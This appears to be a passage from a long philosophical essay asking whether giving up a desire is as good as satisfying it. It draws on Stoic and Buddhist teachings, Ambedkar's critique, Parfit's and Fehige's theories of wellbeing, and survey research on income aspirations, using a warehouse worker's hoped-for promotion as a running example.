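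Fleuss partly misreads Epictetus when she takes him to say that people should act only on what is up to them. He restricts what they desire, not what they do. Helvidius, for example, went to the Senate even though he did not control it. Epoché's *Stoics Are Already Standing Up* disputes Fleuss's view that Epictetus would do nothing about climate breakdown. Scott, in *Stoics Do Care about Social Justice*, quotes Marcus Aurelius's warning that any action without a social purpose tears a person's life apart. But Scott also grants that people are right to worry about a shallow fatalism. Philosophy Now complains that anyone can match a rousing Stoic quotation with a passive one, such as Epictetus's advice to wish for things to happen as they do happen.

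Her point about anger is harder to answer. Protesters risk arrest and their jobs partly because they are angry, and a Stoic tries not to be. Epictetus thought it better to pity wrongdoers than to be angry with them, and best of all to show them their mistake. But a manager who underpays his staff would probably much rather be shown his mistake than face a strike.

### Slaves, women and the parts people play

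The Stoics' record on slavery gives the charge of manipulation more weight. When an African-American reader found it difficult to embrace a philosophy so quiet on the subject, the modern Stoic writer Massimo Pigliucci replied that no Stoic questioned the institution. Robertson's *Did Stoicism Condemn Slavery?* collects passages which suggest that some Stoics may have questioned it. Even so, a slave-owner would have enjoyed how Epictetus, himself a former slave, described a freed slave who can't find a meal, falls into worse kinds of dependence and misses the master who fed and clothed him.

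Musonius Rufus, who taught Epictetus, wanted women to study philosophy, partly because it would make them better housewives. Aikin and McGill-Rutherford (2014), in *Stoicism, Feminism and Autonomy*, argue that this was consistent with Stoic beliefs. The Stoics thought women were as capable of virtue as men, but they also thought that people's duties depend on their roles and that virtue is possible in any role, so they saw no need to change the roles. Helvidius attended the Senate because that was a senator's duty, and by the same reasoning women were expected to stay at home.

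Aikin and McGill-Rutherford find the view consistent but morally wrong. They argue that a person who never gets to make important choices can't fully develop the capacity for choice that Stoics prize. They think a modern Stoic can repair the theory using its own ancient account of duties, which already included a person's choices alongside her nature and circumstances. In the repaired version, shutting women out of public life is an injustice that a Stoic has reason to fight. The repair is good, but it gives up some of the old confidence that circumstances can't affect what matters.

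### A former slave and a rich man

Epictetus and Seneca gave similar advice from very different positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Epictetus spent part of his life as the slave of Epaphroditus, an important administrator at Nero's court. He later walked with a limp, which some accounts attribute to arthritis and others to abuse during his slavery. He gained his freedom, taught in Rome until the emperor Domitian banned philosophers from Italy, and then opened a school in Nicopolis, in north-western Greece. Seneca was one of the richest men in Rome and an adviser to Nero.

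Stoic doctrine counted wealth as a preferred thing, so Seneca could keep his money as long as he was ready to lose it. This suited a rich man, who could keep his estates and tell poorer people that they lacked nothing essential. He also did not always treat rank as irrelevant to virtue. Aikin and McGill-Rutherford point out that in *On Mercy*, addressed to Nero, he wrote that high position helps a good character to show itself, because a judge has more scope than a defendant and a benefactor more than a beggar. If he was right, the worker who gives up on becoming shift lead loses a chance to treat a team well, and he could hardly have told her that the promotion didn't matter.

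Epictetus had no such fortune to protect, so his praise of inner freedom is harder to dismiss as a rich man's excuse. His history doesn't make the doctrine true, and a slave-owner could still have used his story of the unhappy freedman to persuade slaves to accept their position. But Epictetus also compared powerful people to slaves. He imagined telling a man who had twice been consul that he was as much a slave as someone sold three times, and he expected the man to hit him for saying so.

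## How Buddhist practice weakens craving

Epictetus would have tried to correct the warehouse worker's belief that her life will be bad without a raise. The Buddha's advice starts a moment earlier, with the sting she feels when she learns that somebody else got the promotion.

In his first discourse, the Buddha arranged his teaching on suffering (*dukkha*, sometimes translated as "stress") and craving as the Four Noble Truths, in the order a doctor might use: illness, cause, cure and treatment. The treatment is the Noble Eightfold Path, a training in outlook, aims, speech, conduct, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration.

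Each of the four truths comes with a task, so the follower has to understand suffering, abandon craving, experience the end of suffering for herself and develop the path. In *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion*, a translation of the discourse, the Buddha says he did not claim to be awakened until he had seen each truth, seen what it required and done it. Agreeing with the four truths therefore completes only four of the twelve steps.

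Craving also covers more than greed. Koh (2026), in *The Canonical Logic of Prosperity*, lists its three traditional forms as craving for sensual pleasure, for existence and for non-existence. The worker may crave what the extra money would buy, to be somebody, or an end to the misery of wanting the job. If she takes up meditation only because she can't stand being disappointed, she may be replacing one craving with another.

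### Between the feeling and the craving

The Buddha placed craving in a chain of conditions, usually twelve links long, that runs from ignorance to old age and death. The relevant part begins with contact, the meeting of a sense, an object and awareness, as when the worker sees the list of names. Contact produces a feeling, which here means only that the experience is pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. The feeling leads to craving, and craving to clinging, in which she holds on to the promotion and to the idea of herself as someone who has to have it.

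The worker can't do much about contact unless she stops reading noticeboards, and she can't control whether the news stings. Practice comes between the feeling and the craving. The discourses on mindfulness tell a monk to contemplate "feelings as feelings" and to note whether he has any sensual desire, how it arose, how he can give it up and how to keep it from coming back. The worker would notice the sting, recognise it as an unpleasant feeling and watch it fade without adding "I must have that job." She wouldn't have to decide that the job was not worth having.

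Koh considers mindfulness central to the process because it interrupts the habit of imagining that some object will bring fulfilment. But noticing one craving doesn't prevent the next. To prevent more cravings, the follower has to see for herself, repeatedly, that feelings and their causes do not last, until she no longer expects any of them to satisfy her permanently. The Buddha also recommended replacing craving with something better, and described how he had learned to turn his own thoughts from sensuality, ill will and cruelty to renunciation, goodwill and compassion.

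In *Buddhist Economics*, the Thai scholar-monk Payutto bases his account of work and spending on the contrast between craving and *chanda*, the wish to act well. An extract on Urban Dharma gives his example of food. People need to eat to stay strong, but craving adds a wish for delicious tastes that has no natural end and can give them indigestion. By the same reasoning, the worker could apply for the promotion out of *chanda*, because she would run the shift well and could support her mother on the pay.

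### Wanting to stop wanting

In *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, Ānanda, the Buddha's attendant, tells a brahman named Uṇṇābha that the holy life aims to abandon desire, and that its method includes a kind of concentration founded on desire. Uṇṇābha objects that nobody can abandon desire by means of desire, so the path would never end. Ānanda asks whether he had wanted to come to the monastery that day. He had, and the desire ended once he arrived. Ānanda says that the desire to become an arahant, someone who has ended craving completely, likewise ends when a person becomes one.

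The Pali text on Dhamma.gift uses the same word, *chanda*, for both the desire Uṇṇābha wants to abandon and the desire he is supposed to use. The rule that *taṇhā* (craving) is bad and *chanda* is good is therefore a helpful simplification. The traditional commentary reconciles this passage with the rule by explaining that the *chanda* to be abandoned is really craving.

Philosophers revived Uṇṇābha's objection in the twentieth century. Herman, in *A Solution to the Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*, argued that a person who desires to stop desiring has only swapped one desire for another. He proposed that she see there is no way out of this paradox, and let go. Alt, in *There Is No Paradox of Desire in Buddhism*, gave an answer close to Ānanda's. He argued that if the worker succeeds in getting rid of all her other desires, her wish to be rid of them ends too, because a desire ends when someone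 gets what she desired.

John Visvader replied that the mind that produced all those desires would remain and could produce more. The same objection applies to Ānanda's comparison, since Uṇṇābha presumably had other desires after his visit. The comparison shows that the wish to end desire does not defeat itself, but it doesn't show that anyone has fulfilled that wish. For this, Ānanda relies on the doctrine that an arahant has also lost the ignorance from which new cravings grow. Webster, in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, thinks the whole debate rested on too simple an idea of desire, because the early texts do not condemn every kind.

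The Buddhist e-book *Desires* presents the Buddha as a man who "never lowered his expectations". He imagined a happiness so complete that it would leave nothing more to desire, made it his highest priority and judged his other desires by it. On this reading, he gave up small wants because he thought they stood in the way of an enormous one, not to satisfy a larger share of his wants by settling for less.

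### What a follower may test and what a layperson may keep

The Kalamas, the people of the town of Kesaputta, complained to the Buddha that visiting teachers praised their own doctrines and disparaged everyone else's. He told them not to accept a teaching because of tradition, scripture or clever reasoning, or because the speaker was their teacher. He said they should give up whatever they knew for themselves to be harmful and open to criticism by wise people. Then he asked whether greed, hatred and delusion do a person good or harm, and they answered harm.

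Koh points out that the early texts repeatedly describe the teaching as "inviting inspection". In Access to Insight's translation of the first discourse, the Buddha says that the end of suffering "can be verified". This is more than the Epicureans offered their pupils, at least on Nussbaum's account. The worker can observe for a week whether wanting the promotion keeps her awake, but she can't check in this way whether the end of craving also ends rebirth. Testing the larger promise takes years of training, which will have changed her by the time she can judge and report the result.

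The Buddha also did not ask everyone to give up the same things. Monks gave up money, sex and a home, and lived on what people put in their bowls. A layman called Dīghajāṇu told him that people like himself lived in houses crowded with children, wore sandalwood and handled gold and silver, and asked for advice that would suit them. The Buddha advised him to work hard and skilfully, look after his earnings, keep good company and spend less than he earned, but did not tell him to give up sandalwood. For his future lives, he also recommended faith, good conduct, generosity and wisdom.

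In another discourse for laypeople, the Buddha compares the gradual growth of honest wealth to bees gathering and a termite mound rising. He also lists what an employer owes his workers, including wages, care when they are ill, time off and work that suits their strength. The warehouse worker could quote this list to her manager.

Monks also gained from such advice. Ambedkar, the Indian leader whose objection comes below, reproduces in *His Likes and Dislikes* five reasons the Buddha gave for acquiring riches. They include making one's parents, family and workers happy and protecting one's goods from fire and robbers. The fifth is to make offerings to holy men. Because monks lived on alms, they benefited when laypeople earned plenty and parted with it easily. Unlike an employer, who gains from cheaper staff, they did not gain from having poorer followers.

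### The burning house and the five hundred nymphs

The Buddha's followers also told stories in which a teacher uses a trick to lead people to the truth. The most famous comes from a scripture of the Mahayana, a movement that arose some centuries after the Buddha. In Wisdom Library's *The Lotus Sutra*, a rich man's house catches fire with his children playing inside. He considers carrying them out, but there is only one narrow door. He tells them the house is burning, but they don't know what a fire is and go on playing. So he tells them carts drawn by a sheep, a deer and an ox are waiting outside. They rush out, and he gives each of them a magnificent ox-cart.

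The Buddha asks his disciple Shariputra whether the father deceived his children. Shariputra says no, because the man saved their lives. He adds that it would not have been deception even if the father had given them nothing, because he meant to help them escape. In an older translation that The Zen Gateway (2021) reproduces, the father acts from "no other motive but the love of his children". Buddhists call such a method skilful means (*upāya*), teaching fitted to what the hearer can take in.

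Tan (2009), in *(Arahatta) Nanda Sutta*, says bluntly that the father lied, and he is right. Good intentions don't make a false statement true, though they can excuse it. Otherwise, no kind lie would be a deception. The father has an excellent excuse. The fire was real, he tried the truth first, the children were too young to understand it, he lost several carts by lying, and the children found out within minutes what he had done. An employer who praised contentment to keep wages down could claim almost none of these excuses.

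The story also defends the Buddha, but the excuse is weaker in his case because his disciples were adults. Shariputra had believed for years that he had attained nirvana, and he has just learned that it was only a stage, which the Buddha taught because it suited Shariputra at the time. So when Shariputra clears the father of blame, he is judging a method that the Buddha also used on him. He admits that when he first heard the new teaching, he wondered whether Māra, the tempter, was impersonating the Buddha. He decided against it because the Buddha teaches the real path and Māra does not, but that reasoning doesn't help someone who is trying to work out which of them is speaking.

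An older story, *Ud 3:2 Nanda (Nanda Sutta)*, is about the Buddha's half-brother Nanda, a monk who wants to go home because a beautiful woman, her hair half combed, looked up at him as he left and told him to hurry back. The Buddha takes him to a heaven where five hundred nymphs are attending the king of the gods. Nanda says that beside them the woman looks like a burnt monkey without ears or nose. The Buddha guarantees him all five hundred if he remains a monk, so he does. The other monks hear about the bargain and call him a hired man. Ashamed, he goes off alone, practises in earnest and becomes an arahant. When he releases the Buddha from the promise, the Buddha replies that Nanda's freedom from clinging had already done so.

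Dhammapāla, who wrote a commentary on the story in about the fifth century, compared the Buddha to a physician who softens a patient's bad humours with oil before purging them. Tan argues that the Buddha did not lie, because a monk who lived well could expect rebirth in a heaven, and Nanda stopped wanting the promised reward before he could receive it. Tan also quotes the opposing view, that the Buddha deceived Nanda into doing something good for him from the wrong motive.

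If heavens exist, the promise was not a lie. But on Tan's own account, the Buddha knew how Nanda would react when Nanda himself didn't. The way Nanda became a monk is harder to defend. According to the commentaries Tan summarises, the Buddha visited him during his wedding festivities, handed him his alms bowl and left. Nanda was too respectful to give the bowl back, so he followed the Buddha to the monastery. When the Buddha asked whether he would like to be a monk, he couldn't bring himself to refuse. Tan answers that other people did refuse the Buddha.

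Nanda's eventual gratitude counts for something, but by then he no longer had the wants he had when he followed the Buddha with the bowl. Nobody in the story asks the woman with the half-combed hair what she thinks. If Nanda had promised to marry her, his enlightenment did not settle her claim on him.

### Ambedkar's objection

B. R. Ambedkar led India's Dalits, whom higher castes treated as untouchable. In 1927, in the town of Mahad, he took a crowd of them to drink from a public water tank that caste Hindus had kept for themselves. It would have been absurd to blame the marchers' trouble on a craving for water.

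B. R. Ambedkar became a Buddhist in 1956, less than two months before he died, but he didn't accept the Four Noble Truths as they stood. In the *Introduction* to *The Buddha and His Dhamma*, he writes that they "deny hope to man" and make the Buddha's message a gospel of pessimism. If birth, death and rebirth are all sorrow, he asks, what can religion do for anybody? He wonders whether monks added the truths later.

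This charge is unfair to the four truths, since two of them concern the end of suffering and how to reach it. A teacher writing for the Vipassana Research Institute recalls that as a teenager he heard a missionary make the same charge and found it logical, then felt ashamed years later when he understood the truths for himself. Ambedkar did not hold to the charge consistently either. According to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of *The Buddha and his Dhamma*, he defends the Buddha against it later in the book, arguing that the Buddha cared most about removing suffering.

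A better objection lies behind the complaint about pessimism. In Love of All Wisdom's *My complicated relationship with B.R. Ambedkar* (2025), the philosopher Amod Lele suggests that Ambedkar really disliked how the Four Noble Truths turn attention to the mental causes of suffering and away from social and political ones. Someone who blames a Dalit's misery on the Dalit's own craving excuses the rest of the village for its part in causing it.

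Ambedkar's remedy was to reinterpret the tradition. In a speech available as *Buddha or Karl Marx* (2023), he says that the Buddha often used the word *dukkha* to mean poverty. The Buddha does call poverty suffering for a layperson in one discourse, which gives this claim some support. But his first discourse begins its list of sufferings with birth, ageing and death, which affect the rich as well as the poor.

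He did better with craving. In *What is Dhamma*, he insists that contentment does not mean "meekness or surrender to circumstances", and that the Buddha never told sufferers not to change their condition. He then quotes a less familiar version of the chain, in which craving leads people to pursue gain, possess things, grow miserly and guard what they have, and finally to fight, quarrel and lie. He calls this the correct analysis of class struggle. On this account, a person may suffer because of someone else's craving, as when a landlord's greed keeps a labourer hungry however little the labourer wants.

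Ambedkar had to stretch the meaning of the texts elsewhere. He claims that the Buddha's sermon on fire only warns people not to add fuel to their passions, and that Nibbana means enough control over passion to live rightly. Yet in the passage he has just quoted, the Buddha says that a noble person becomes free by being rid of passion.

Lele, who comes from a Marathi brahmin family and says his ancestors oppressed Ambedkar's, criticises Ambedkar uneasily. He considers the second noble truth so central to Buddhism that he compares a Buddhist who rejects the four noble truths to a Christian who sees nothing special about Jesus. His argument may settle whether Ambedkar was a Buddhist, but not whether he was right about suffering.

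A reader of Lele's post proposes a compromise based on Thich Nhat Hanh, the Vietnamese Zen teacher who helped found socially engaged Buddhism. He took the second truth to cover mental afflictions in general, including craving, and the reader asks whether it could also include social causes. Lele answers that this reading does not match the early discourse. The compromise also conflicts with the Buddha's promise that a person can end all her suffering by training her own mind, because that training cannot remove causes such as unjust laws.

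Payutto's *Buddhist Economics*, which the International Network of Engaged Buddhists carries on its website, accepts the traditional Buddhist diagnosis of craving but denies that it makes people passive. Payutto says that Buddhists always pair contentment with effort, and that the purpose of contentment is to free the time and energy people spend on selfish desires so they can use it to improve their lives. This argument counters employers who hope that contented workers will neglect their own interests. It offers less to workers who already make every effort and are being cheated by someone else.

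### The king who gave nothing to the poor

Ambedkar's opponents and admirers can both cite a fable in which the Buddha does blame a ruler. In the *Cakkavatti-Sīhanāda Sutta*, a good king's duties include protecting his people, beasts and birds, and giving property to those in need. Seven kings in a row fulfil these duties. The eighth prefers his own ideas, and when his ministers remind him of his duties, he sets up guards but gives the poor nothing. Poverty spreads, and a man steals. When he tells the king he has nothing to live on, the king gives him enough to support his family and start a business.

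Other people hear that thieves receive property, so they steal too. The king then makes an example of one thief by having him marched through the streets to the sound of a drum and beheaded. Following his example, his subjects have swords made and begin beheading the people they rob. Lying, slander and cruelty follow, and human lives shrink from 80,000 years to ten. Eventually, for a week, people mistake each other for wild beasts and kill on sight.

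The introduction to *The Wheel-turning Emperor*, another translation, attributes the decline to people's unskilful behaviour. This is true but incomplete, because each time the Buddha repeats the order of events, the king's failure to give comes first. The recovery fits the introduction's explanation better, since it begins when a few survivors come out of hiding and agree to stop killing, without a king's help.

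In *Cakka,vatti Sīha,nāda Sutta*, Tan (2008) thinks monks probably composed the discourse in the time of the emperor Ashoka, in the third century BCE, as a kind of memorandum on good government. He also quotes the scholar Steven Collins, who finds irony and humour in the discourse and suggests that its long story of rise and fall was meant to loosen the audience's attachment to worldly time. The Buddha does open by telling his monks to be islands to themselves. But listeners can find the king funny only if they see that he caused the thieving.

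Nobody in the fable advises the poor to want less or says that they may demand the property as their due. In Feinberg's terms, the king has a duty to give, but the discourse leaves open whether the needy have a claim against him. The first thief comes closest to making such a claim when he tells the king he has nothing to live on, though the man whom the king beheads gives the same answer.

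## Whether losing a desire is as good as satisfying it

The king in the Buddhist fable gave the first thief enough to support his family. He could instead have sent a monk to teach the man not to mind being poor. Whether the thief would then have been as well off depends on what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorts theories about this into three kinds. Hedonists think a person's life goes well if she is happy, and desire theorists think it goes well if she gets what she wants. Objective-list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and developing one's abilities, are good for people whether they want them or not.

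### What a person loses along with a desire

To a hedonist, an unmet desire is bad because of how it feels. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (Breakey, 2010) describes four ways in which hopeless desires make people unhappy. They bring disappointment, they cause fear and stress while the outcome is outside the person's control, the wanting can itself be uncomfortable, and they compete with other desires for time and effort. If the warehouse worker stops wanting the promotion, all of this ends. But she also misses whatever pleasure the job would have given her, so for a hedonist, losing the desire is as good as getting the promotion only if having the job would have felt no better than not wanting it. Most hedonists would need to know more about the job to decide that. Epicurus thought pleasure had a ceiling, so he could say that losing any desire would be as good for her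 as satisfying it, provided she was otherwise free of pain and fear.

Desire theorists care whether people get what they want, even if they never find out. Parfit gives the example of someone who strongly wants not to be deceived. If other people deceive him successfully, his experience is the same as if they had been honest. But his life goes worse on what Parfit calls the Success Theory, which counts all of a person's desires about their own life.

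These philosophers also count calm preferences as desires. A Stoic who prefers to be shift lead, but calmly accepts being turned down, still has an unfulfilled desire in their sense. Since she feels no distress, a hedonist would say that she has lost only the pleasures of the job, but a Success Theorist would say that her life has gone a little worse because she still has the preference. To avoid that, she would have to stop preferring the job.

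An objective-list theorist would say it depends on what the desire was for. If running a shift would develop the worker's abilities, she misses out on that good whether or not she still wants it, and losing the desire only stops her from minding. If she wanted a statue of herself, she probably loses nothing of value by going without one.

Breakey replies that people who adapt to their limits may be moving towards objective goods. Nobody is worse off for giving up a childhood wish to fly, an example he takes from Nussbaum. He is right about flying, but the example doesn't help much when someone gives up wanting a job that somebody else in the same building is doing. He also suggests that when people can't adapt and sink into helplessness, they may be revealing a real need. Perhaps they are, but people can also get used to going without things they need, so adapting doesn't show that the need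 wasn't real.

Parfit was drawn to a combined view, on which it is good for a person to have worthwhile things while strongly wanting them. On this view, the worker would lose something if she stopped caring about a worthwhile job, even if she got it the next day.

### Adding up satisfied desires

Most people have many desires, and Hemmerich (2023) argues in *Trivially Satisfied Desires* that a desire theorist needs a rule for combining them. Parfit describes a simple rule that assigns a positive number to each fulfilled desire and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, with numbers further from zero for stronger desires, and then adds them up. He calls theories that use this rule Summative.

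The worker began with ten wants, six of which were met. The table scores her wants by the fraction met, by Parfit's sum with each want worth one point, and by a rule that gives no points for a met want.

| Scoring rule | Now | Gets the other four | Drops the other four | Drops all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of wants met | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | undefined |
| +1 if met, −1 if unmet | 2 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
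| 0 if met, −1 if unmet | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the four unmet wants raises her summed score by 4, while satisfying them raises it by 8. Dropping the wants she has already met would lower it. So a Summative theorist can recommend giving up hopeless desires without recommending that people want as little as possible.

But she could also raise her score by acquiring new desires that are easy to meet. Parfit imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will make sure she always has a supply. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful unless she has to wait more than an hour, and the injection feels like nothing. She would rather not be an addict, but this preference is weaker than her desire each morning. Suppose frustrating the preference counts for −100 in total, and satisfying the desire counts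 for +5 each morning. By the twenty-first morning, the sum implies that the drug has made her life go better. Parfit finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree.

One response is to stop awarding points for satisfaction, as in the last row of the table. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good if everything else is equal. He calls this antifrustrationism. Peter Singer compares it to a ledger in which a new desire is a debt and satisfying it only pays the debt off. On this scoring, satisfying the addict's craving each morning adds nothing, while her wish to be free of the drug still counts against the injection, so the injection harms her. In Fehige's gentler example, someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red.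 Fehige doubts that this does Kate a favour.

If Fehige is right, losing a desire is exactly as good as satisfying it, provided everything else is equal. But the promotion would also bring the worker money, which she wants for rent. If she loses only her desire for the promotion, she still has an unmet desire to pay the rent, so even an antifrustrationist has a reason to prefer that she get the promotion.

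Fehige accepts the view's bleak implication that a life in which every desire is satisfied scores 0, the same as never having been born, and that a single unmet desire makes a life worse than that. Introducing a friend to a dish she will come to love also seems kind, though on this view creating a desire and satisfying it does her no good. An antifrustrationist can reply that the friend already wanted to enjoy her food. It is harder to find an existing desire that explains why a newborn baby, who has no plans for the next eighty years, would lose a lot by dying.

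The example of Kate's pill may also persuade people for the wrong reason, which is that a red tree isn't worth much to anyone. If the pill had given Kate a love of music, in a city with free concerts every week, it would look much more like a favour.

### Judging a life as a whole

Parfit keeps the idea that satisfying desires is valuable but changes which desires count. He first considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. That would exclude the addict's desire for the drug, but someone in agony would also prefer not to have her desire for the agony to stop, and ignoring that desire would imply that agony isn't bad for her. So he turns to global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The addict would prefer a life without the drug, and she already took her morning desires for it into account in forming that preference, so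 they aren't counted again.

Parfit also compares fifty superb years with an endless life that is always just barely worth living. If we add up the small daily satisfactions, the endless life eventually has the larger total. Parfit thinks the fifty years would be better, and that, comparing the two lives as wholes, he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he led.

A global preference can depend on which life a person ends up living. The worker might be glad of her choice whether she gave up on the promotion or persisted. Parfit gives a similar example of choosing between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. He says we should compare the strength of the preferences a person would have had in each alternative. If the worker would be mildly glad to have given up and very glad to have persisted and succeeded, persisting and succeeding would have been better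 for her. So another life could have been better for someone even if she would be glad of whichever one she chose. An employer can't show that his workers are better off just by pointing out that they are happy they stopped asking for more.

But comparing strength of feeling won't help if the procedure that changes a person's desires also makes her delighted with the result. *The Desire Machine* describes an imaginary operation that makes a patient want everything that happens. She has no unmet desires, but she sinks into lethargy because she never wants to change anything. A forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, imagines a pill that makes a happy person abandon her career and the people she loves but raises her lifetime wellbeing. It concludes that the pill could be worse for someone who would rather honour her existing attachments.

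*The Desire Machine* argues that judging a change of desire by the desires a person had before it would rule out almost every change, including the one that turns a child who wants to be an astronaut into an adult who doesn't. If we judge the change only by the desires she has afterwards, then desires that are easy to satisfy are better, and desires for what has already happened are best of all. Requiring her new desires to be consistent with one another isn't enough either, since someone who wants nothing is perfectly consistent.

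The paper itself proposes that desires can be fitting or unfitting, as fear is fitting when the thing feared is dangerous. A satisfied desire then adds more to a person's wellbeing the more desirable its object is. The patient comes out of the operation wanting all the injustice in the world, and satisfying that desire does her little or no good. What is desirable can differ between individuals. It is fitting for a dog to want dog food, and running a shift might be worth wanting for the worker but not for a colleague who hates giving orders. This gives a better answer than counting satisfied desires, but it requires someone to judge which of the worker's desires are worth having, and her employer may be eager to do so.

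### A mind that craves nothing

Lukas Gloor, a philosopher who writes about reducing suffering, defends a view he calls tranquilism, on which a moment of experience is as good as it can be when it contains no craving for it to be different. Pleasure and quiet contentment are both ways to reach that state. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) groups tranquilism with Buddhist and Epicurean views as concerned only with experience. Fehige counts an unmet preference as bad even if the person never learns that it is unmet, whereas a tranquilist counts only cravings that somebody feels.

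If losing a desire is as good as satisfying it, a worker celebrating her promotion and a worker drinking tea with no thought of promotion could be having equally good evenings. Many people would find this hard to accept. Most of them would also accept an hour of boredom in return for a thousand years of joy, but if joy is no better than the absence of craving, that life would be slightly worse than never having lived. Someone under a general anaesthetic also craves nothing, but that doesn't seem to make her condition enviable.

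A tranquilist can answer that the tea drinker lacks nothing from her own point of view, and that joy looks better only to people who crave it. This explains why she doesn't complain, but not why she would be wrong to choose the celebration if someone offered her both. Gloor allows that people have goals as well as cravings, and he doesn't present tranquilism as a complete account of what matters, so the worker's goal of running a shift well could still be worth keeping.

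### When to keep a desire

Suppose the worker has to decide whether to go on wanting the promotion. Let *p* be the probability that she gets it, *g* what she gains if she does, and *f* what the frustration costs her if she doesn't. On average, keeping the desire is worth

*p*·*g* − (1 − *p*)·*f*

and dropping it is worth 0. If *g* is 10, *f* is 5 and *p* is 0.5, keeping it is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If an adviser tells her that *p* is only 0.2, it appears to be worth 2 − 4 = −2, and she will drop a desire that was worth keeping. (Misreporting the odds is one way to manipulate somebody.) With these values of *g* and *f*, the answer changes at *p* = 1/3.

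Breakey also counts the burden of pursuing a desire, such as the time and effort it takes. If that burden counts as −3, keeping a desire that has an even chance of being satisfied is worth −0.5.

For an antifrustrationist *g* is 0, because satisfaction adds nothing. The formula becomes −(1 − *p*)·*f*, which is below zero whenever *p* is less than 1 and frustration is bad. On this view, we should give up every uncertain desire. A mother who has a 99 per cent chance of seeing her daughter tomorrow would be better off by 0.05 not wanting to see her. Fehige can say that dropping this desire would frustrate others, such as her desire to be a loving mother, but those desires are uncertain too.

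The value of 0 for dropping a desire is also debatable. If past desires count, as they do on the Success Theory, the two years in which she wanted the promotion and didn't get it still count against her. An adult's unfulfilled childhood wish to be an astronaut would count in the same way. Parfit suspects that counting past desires is a weakness of the theory.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but people who want something usually do something about it. *Self-Management* (Bovens 2021) gives the example of a grossly underpaid worker who develops simple tastes when perhaps she should knock on the boss's door and demand a raise. Suppose her chance of a raise is 0.2 if she keeps quiet and 0.5 if she asks, and the stress of asking counts as −1. Keeping the desire and asking is then worth 1.5, but if she considers only her chances so far, she will value keeping the desire at −2 and give it up. Bovens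 also thinks that believing one can meet a challenge may help one meet it. He accepts that adapting can be the best course when nothing the worker does could change her situation.

A Stoic would try for the job without longing for it. If getting it would be worth 8 to her in that frame of mind, then at even odds the attempt is worth 4, which is better than keeping the desire or giving up. This result depends on whether she would try as hard without the longing.

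Trying may be worth something even when it fails. The patient in *The Desire Machine* has no projects left, so she has lost the value of trying along with her frustrations. Breakey denies that adapting one's desires has to limit a life in this way, because the Stoics found satisfaction in acting well while pursuing a goal. If the effort is worth more than 2 to the worker, keeping the desire is better than losing it, even with a 0.2 chance of satisfying it.

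The formula also covers only her own wellbeing. Parfit describes meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it, the recovery hardly benefits Parfit. *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* explains such cases by distinguishing what a person wants from the person for whose sake she wants it. The worker might want more notice of shifts for the sake of thirty colleagues with small children. With a 0.2 chance of success, her own score for wanting it might be −2. But if success would give each colleague a gain of 10, their total expected gain is 60, and they may have a claim to proper notice whatever she decides to want.

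## What studies find when people lower their wants

The formula for when to keep a desire used invented numbers for what the warehouse worker would gain and how much frustration would hurt her. But economists and psychologists have compared people who want more with people who want less and, in some experiments, tried to change how much people want something or how much they mind going without it.

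### The income people call enough

Between 1992 and 1994, interviewers asked people across Switzerland how satisfied they were with their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10, and what monthly income they would call "sufficient" for their household. Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, analysed 4,462 of the replies. Among people with the same income and similar age, health, employment and family, those who named a sufficient income twice as high as others did were on average 0.27 points less satisfied.

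In his model, satisfaction depends on household income *Y* and sufficient income *S* through the expression

0.426 · ln *Y* − 0.384 · ln *S*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling *Y* adds about 0.30 points and doubling *S* takes away about 0.27. If both double, satisfaction rises by 0.03, which Stutzer could not distinguish from zero. So what seems to matter is the ratio of the two. This is close to Carlyle's fraction, with francs in place of wants, and halving one's idea of enough goes with nearly as much extra satisfaction as doubling one's income.

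Neither makes a large difference. Unemployed people in the survey scored 1.5 points lower than employed people with the same income. These figures suggest that a worker who lost her job and then halved the income she called sufficient would regain less than a fifth of those 1.5 points.

The figures also come from a single survey, so they don't show that lowering one's idea of enough makes anyone happier. Unhappy people may name a high figure because they hope money would help. When Stutzer left out the 137 least satisfied people to check for this, the link weakened but did not disappear. An anxious temperament could also make people less satisfied and lead them to name higher figures. Stutzer tried to account for this by using only the differences in aspiration that came from the wealth of people's communities, but most of these estimates were too imprecise to settle much.

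"Sufficient" is also ambiguous. Someone with a high rent will name a higher figure than someone with a low one, even if both have simple tastes. Stutzer also used answers to a second question, about the least a household could live on without going into debt, which included rent, insurance and taxes. A figure twice as high went with 0.22 points less satisfaction, nearly as large a difference as with the first question. Some of what he calls aspiration may therefore be the cost of things that Epicurus considered necessary.

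People seem to raise their idea of enough more easily than they lower it. Compared with people on the same income whose finances had not changed, those who had once been much better off named a sufficient income about 13 per cent higher. Those who had once been much worse off named one only about 4 per cent lower, and that difference could be due to chance. Where average incomes were 10 per cent higher, people in contact with their neighbours named a figure 2.3 per cent higher, compared with 1.2 per cent for people who kept to themselves. The influence of neighbours may be one reason why it helped Epicurus's pupils to practise with like-minded friends.

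### Letting go of a goal and finding another

People often lower their goals without any philosopher's help. Theobald and colleagues (2025), in *How much do people revise their goals*, reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.51 with the gap between the goal and the result. (A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated in a straight-line sense, and 1 or −1 means that one predicts the other perfectly.)

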